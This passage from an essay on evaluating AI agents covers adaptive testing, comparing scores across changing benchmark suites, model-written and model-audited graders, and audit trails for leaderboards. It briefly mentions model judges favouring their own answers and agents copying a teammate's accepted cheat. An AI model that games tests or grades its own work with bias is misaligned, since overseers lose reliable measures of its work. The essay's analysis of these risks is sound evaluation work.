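I worry more about the revisions than the monitoring. Suppose the shop's agent begins refunding postage by mistake, and customers start asking for it. An evaluation agent might treat postage refunds as a new kind of request and write tests that expect them, so the mistake would pass. The evaluation agent can safely draft changes to expected results, but a person who knows the policy should approve them.

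Koc's talk also refers to *adaptive testing*, which solves a narrower problem. It selects the most informative questions from an existing collection. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, model the chance that a language model answers a question correctly as

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets it right anyway. When *c* is zero, the information from one answer is *a*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of success. A question that it gets right 99% of the time provides about 25 times less.

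Their system, ATLAS, picks a question at random from the five most informative, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, it needed only 41 of 5,600 questions to estimate a model's ability closely. But no selection method can test an agent on subscriptions if the shop's collection has no questions about them. ATLAS also discards questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time, which would remove most of a regression suite.

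She and Lin recommend reselecting even a well-chosen subset of benchmark questions after a material change to the model, prompts, tools or surrounding software, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also advise occasionally running the full benchmark to check the subset.

### Relevance against comparability

Suppose the shop replaces its old suite with a harder one at about the time it releases version 2 of its agent.

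| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 92% | 40% |
| Version 2 | 94% | 62% |

If the shop runs only version 2 on the new suite, its scores go from 92% to 94% to 62%, which looks like a steep decline. Running version 1 on the new suite as well gives 40%, so version 2 is 22 points better on the harder work. If each suite has 100 unrelated tasks, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the gain is probably real. The two-point gain on the old suite is well within its margin of 7 points, so it could be chance.

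Version 1 scores 52 points lower on the new suite and version 2 only 32 points lower, so the shop can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed amount. It has to run both versions on both suites while version 1 still works. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results, partly because some were no longer available. It had tested two of the 14 models on the new tasks shortly before their developers withdrew them.

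METR's results show how comparing estimates from different suites can mislead. On the old suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes and the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173. On the new suite, GPT-5's estimate rose to 214 minutes, and METR did not re-estimate the later model. Anyone who compared 214 with 173 would conclude that the later model was worse. With the new suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 also fell by 57%, and the doubling time of the trend since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

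METR had also changed its evaluation harness, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new harnesses. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old harness, but METR concluded that the change of harness explained only a small part of the new estimates. It published the data for both task suites, so readers can check this conclusion.

Companies that use their own suites face the same problem. According to handfuloflight's *CursorBench 3.1*, Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on that version of the suite at its highest setting. Cursor reports that the newer Fable 5.2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench 4.1. Because the versions differ, the two scores don't show which model is better.

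Excluding a few tasks can also change a score. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. A score of 80% on 484 tasks could be anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6% on all 500, depending on how the agent would have done on the missing 16.

A new grader can also change scores, which is one reason to publish its version number. Before switching, the team should run the old and new graders on the same stored trials and list every verdict that differs. Suppose the new grader changes 30 of 500 trials from fail to pass and 10 from pass to fail. The score rises by only four percentage points, but the team has 40 changed verdicts to inspect. Any of them could reveal a fault in the new grader or in the regrading software, like the fault that removed tools from τ²-bench's telecom tests. The team should also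 compare results before and after any change to the statistical analysis. 4o4-ai reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20%.

The conflict is easier to manage if the team treats its regression and capability suites differently. A regression suite should change slowly, because its purpose is to compare each version of the agent with the last. A capability suite has to change as the agent's work changes, and the team needs to relate new scores to old ones only when the tasks change.

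### Models that write, audit and grade tests

No team has enough people to do all this by hand, so models increasingly write the tests and grade the results. This risks circularity. Suppose the shop counts its returns period from the date of purchase, but a model assumes it starts on delivery. If the same model writes the test, serves the customer and grades the result, it can get a perfect score with the wrong rule.

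In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this kind of error when they asked 19 models to write graders for 222 agent tasks. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 on a normalised average of sensitivity and specificity. Their graders were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, and most of the wrong rejections came from graders that accepted no solution. The models often missed the problem because they tested their graders only on solutions that shared the same mistaken assumptions, or never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

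When AI agents write the tests for other agents, a check from outside the model can catch mistakes in those tests. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read, and another agent writes the tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program. The original is real open-source software, so a test based on a model's false belief about it will fail this check. But the check can't show that the tests cover enough of the program's behaviour, or that they are fair to an agent that has only partial documentation.

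Models can also audit graders that people wrote. In *Veritas* (2026), one agent reads a grader's code and looks for answers that the grader would misjudge. A second agent, which sees only the finding and the code, tries to refute the finding. The researchers count a defect only after running the answer through the grader. They confirmed defects in 27 of 82 task graders from Agents' Last Exam. In 72 of 500 tasks on MCP-Atlas, the model judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

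Running the answer proves how the grader scores it. Whether the grader should have accepted it depends on what the task means, and a person may have to decide that when the wording is unclear. Such an audit also can't count defects that neither agent thought of. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers found more broken tasks than the agent-assisted process did.

Model judges also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that all eight models tested as judges of medical answers favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. A grading rubric did not remove the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding the names does not solve the problem. The study recommends panels of judges from different model families.

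*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) measures a model's bias toward itself as the rank it gives itself minus the average rank other models give it. If a model ranks itself second and three others rank it third, fourth and fifth, its bias is −2. The same measure also applies when a model writes the test questions. But it detects only disagreement between models, so, like a mixed panel, it misses any preference they all share.

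Scores can also rise when the same rubric is used both to improve an agent's work and to grade it. Shi and colleagues gave agents advice based on their grading rubric, then used the rubric again to grade the revised work. Scores rose by an average of 10 points across 19 combinations of model and harness. GLM models both turned the rubric's findings into advice and graded the results. People had helped to design the rubric and calibrate the judge, so the gain probably reflects some real improvement. It would be more convincing if users who had never seen the rubric preferred the revised versions.

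People therefore have to decide what counts as good work and approve changes to that standard. They also have to label some new trials whenever the agent or the grader changes. This doesn't have to take many people. In *Async-RBench* (2026), reviewers checked a random sample of 405 run records and agreed with the automatic grading on 96.6% of items.

Designing worthwhile tests still seems to need people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results on the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. This may change quickly, but for now a team should not assume that a model that can write many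 tests can also identify which ones are worth running.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for published scores. The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the developers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developers would publish a second score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks.

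Disclosure matters most for private benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it. If the benchmark had 100 unrelated tasks, the margin of error on that 4.6-point difference would be about 13 points, and with 2,000 it would be about 3. Without knowing the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

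The main objection is that publishing a complete trail would spoil the test. If developers publish the hidden function names a test expects, agents can learn them. Verdicts on individual tasks are hard to interpret unless the tasks are published too, and then the tasks are no longer secret. Replacing tasks on a schedule solves much of this problem. Developers could publish totals and error estimates while the tasks are in use, let an outside auditor inspect the details, and release the tasks and verdicts when they retire them. OpenAI could have published its verdicts on SWE-bench Verified when it stopped using the benchmark, since the tasks were already public.

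I think the norm is right for any score that a company uses to sell a product. It would have exposed many of the errors in published benchmarks sooner, with little work compared with building them. It would help less with the buyer's other problem, because even a perfectly documented test of Python repairs is little evidence of how an agent handles refunds. For its own suite, the shop needs only a simple version, such as a dated list of changes with the reason for each and who approved it.

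### Long tasks and teams of agents

Longer tasks make every part of an evaluation more expensive. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, measuring its difficulty costs $12,000 before any agent attempts it. A team will therefore run fewer tasks and trials, which widens the margins of error.

Partial credit can recover some of the lost information. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several components, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. In a ten-stage job, checks at each stage can show where the agent went wrong. But ten related checks provide less information than ten separate trials, and whether the job is done should still be judged by the final result.

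Fixed sets of tasks may become less useful for evaluating agents that work for hours. Ryhl (2026), in *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, argues that current methods are insufficient for these agents. An evaluator that can investigate a finished project, run it and look for faults could judge results that nobody specified in advance. This evaluator would also be a complex agent, so its errors would need to be measured too.

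An evaluation of a team of agents also has to determine which agent caused a failure. The 200 test tasks in *Async-RBench* begin with 621 subtasks in total, and 43.5% of the tasks start with at least four subagents, which are agents that each handle part of the job. A final grade can't show whether a subagent made a mistake or the coordinating agent ignored a correct report. The evaluation harness has to record each message with its sender, recipient and time, because the same messages can lead to different results if they arrive in a different order.

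A shop with four cooperating agents, each available in three versions, would have 81 possible teams. It can't test them all, but it can replace one agent at a time and rerun the whole team's regression suite. It should also compare the team with a single agent given the same tasks and budget, since the team may cost more without doing better. Testing each agent alone can find faults, but it would miss problems that arise only between agents, such as the cheating that spread when agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted.
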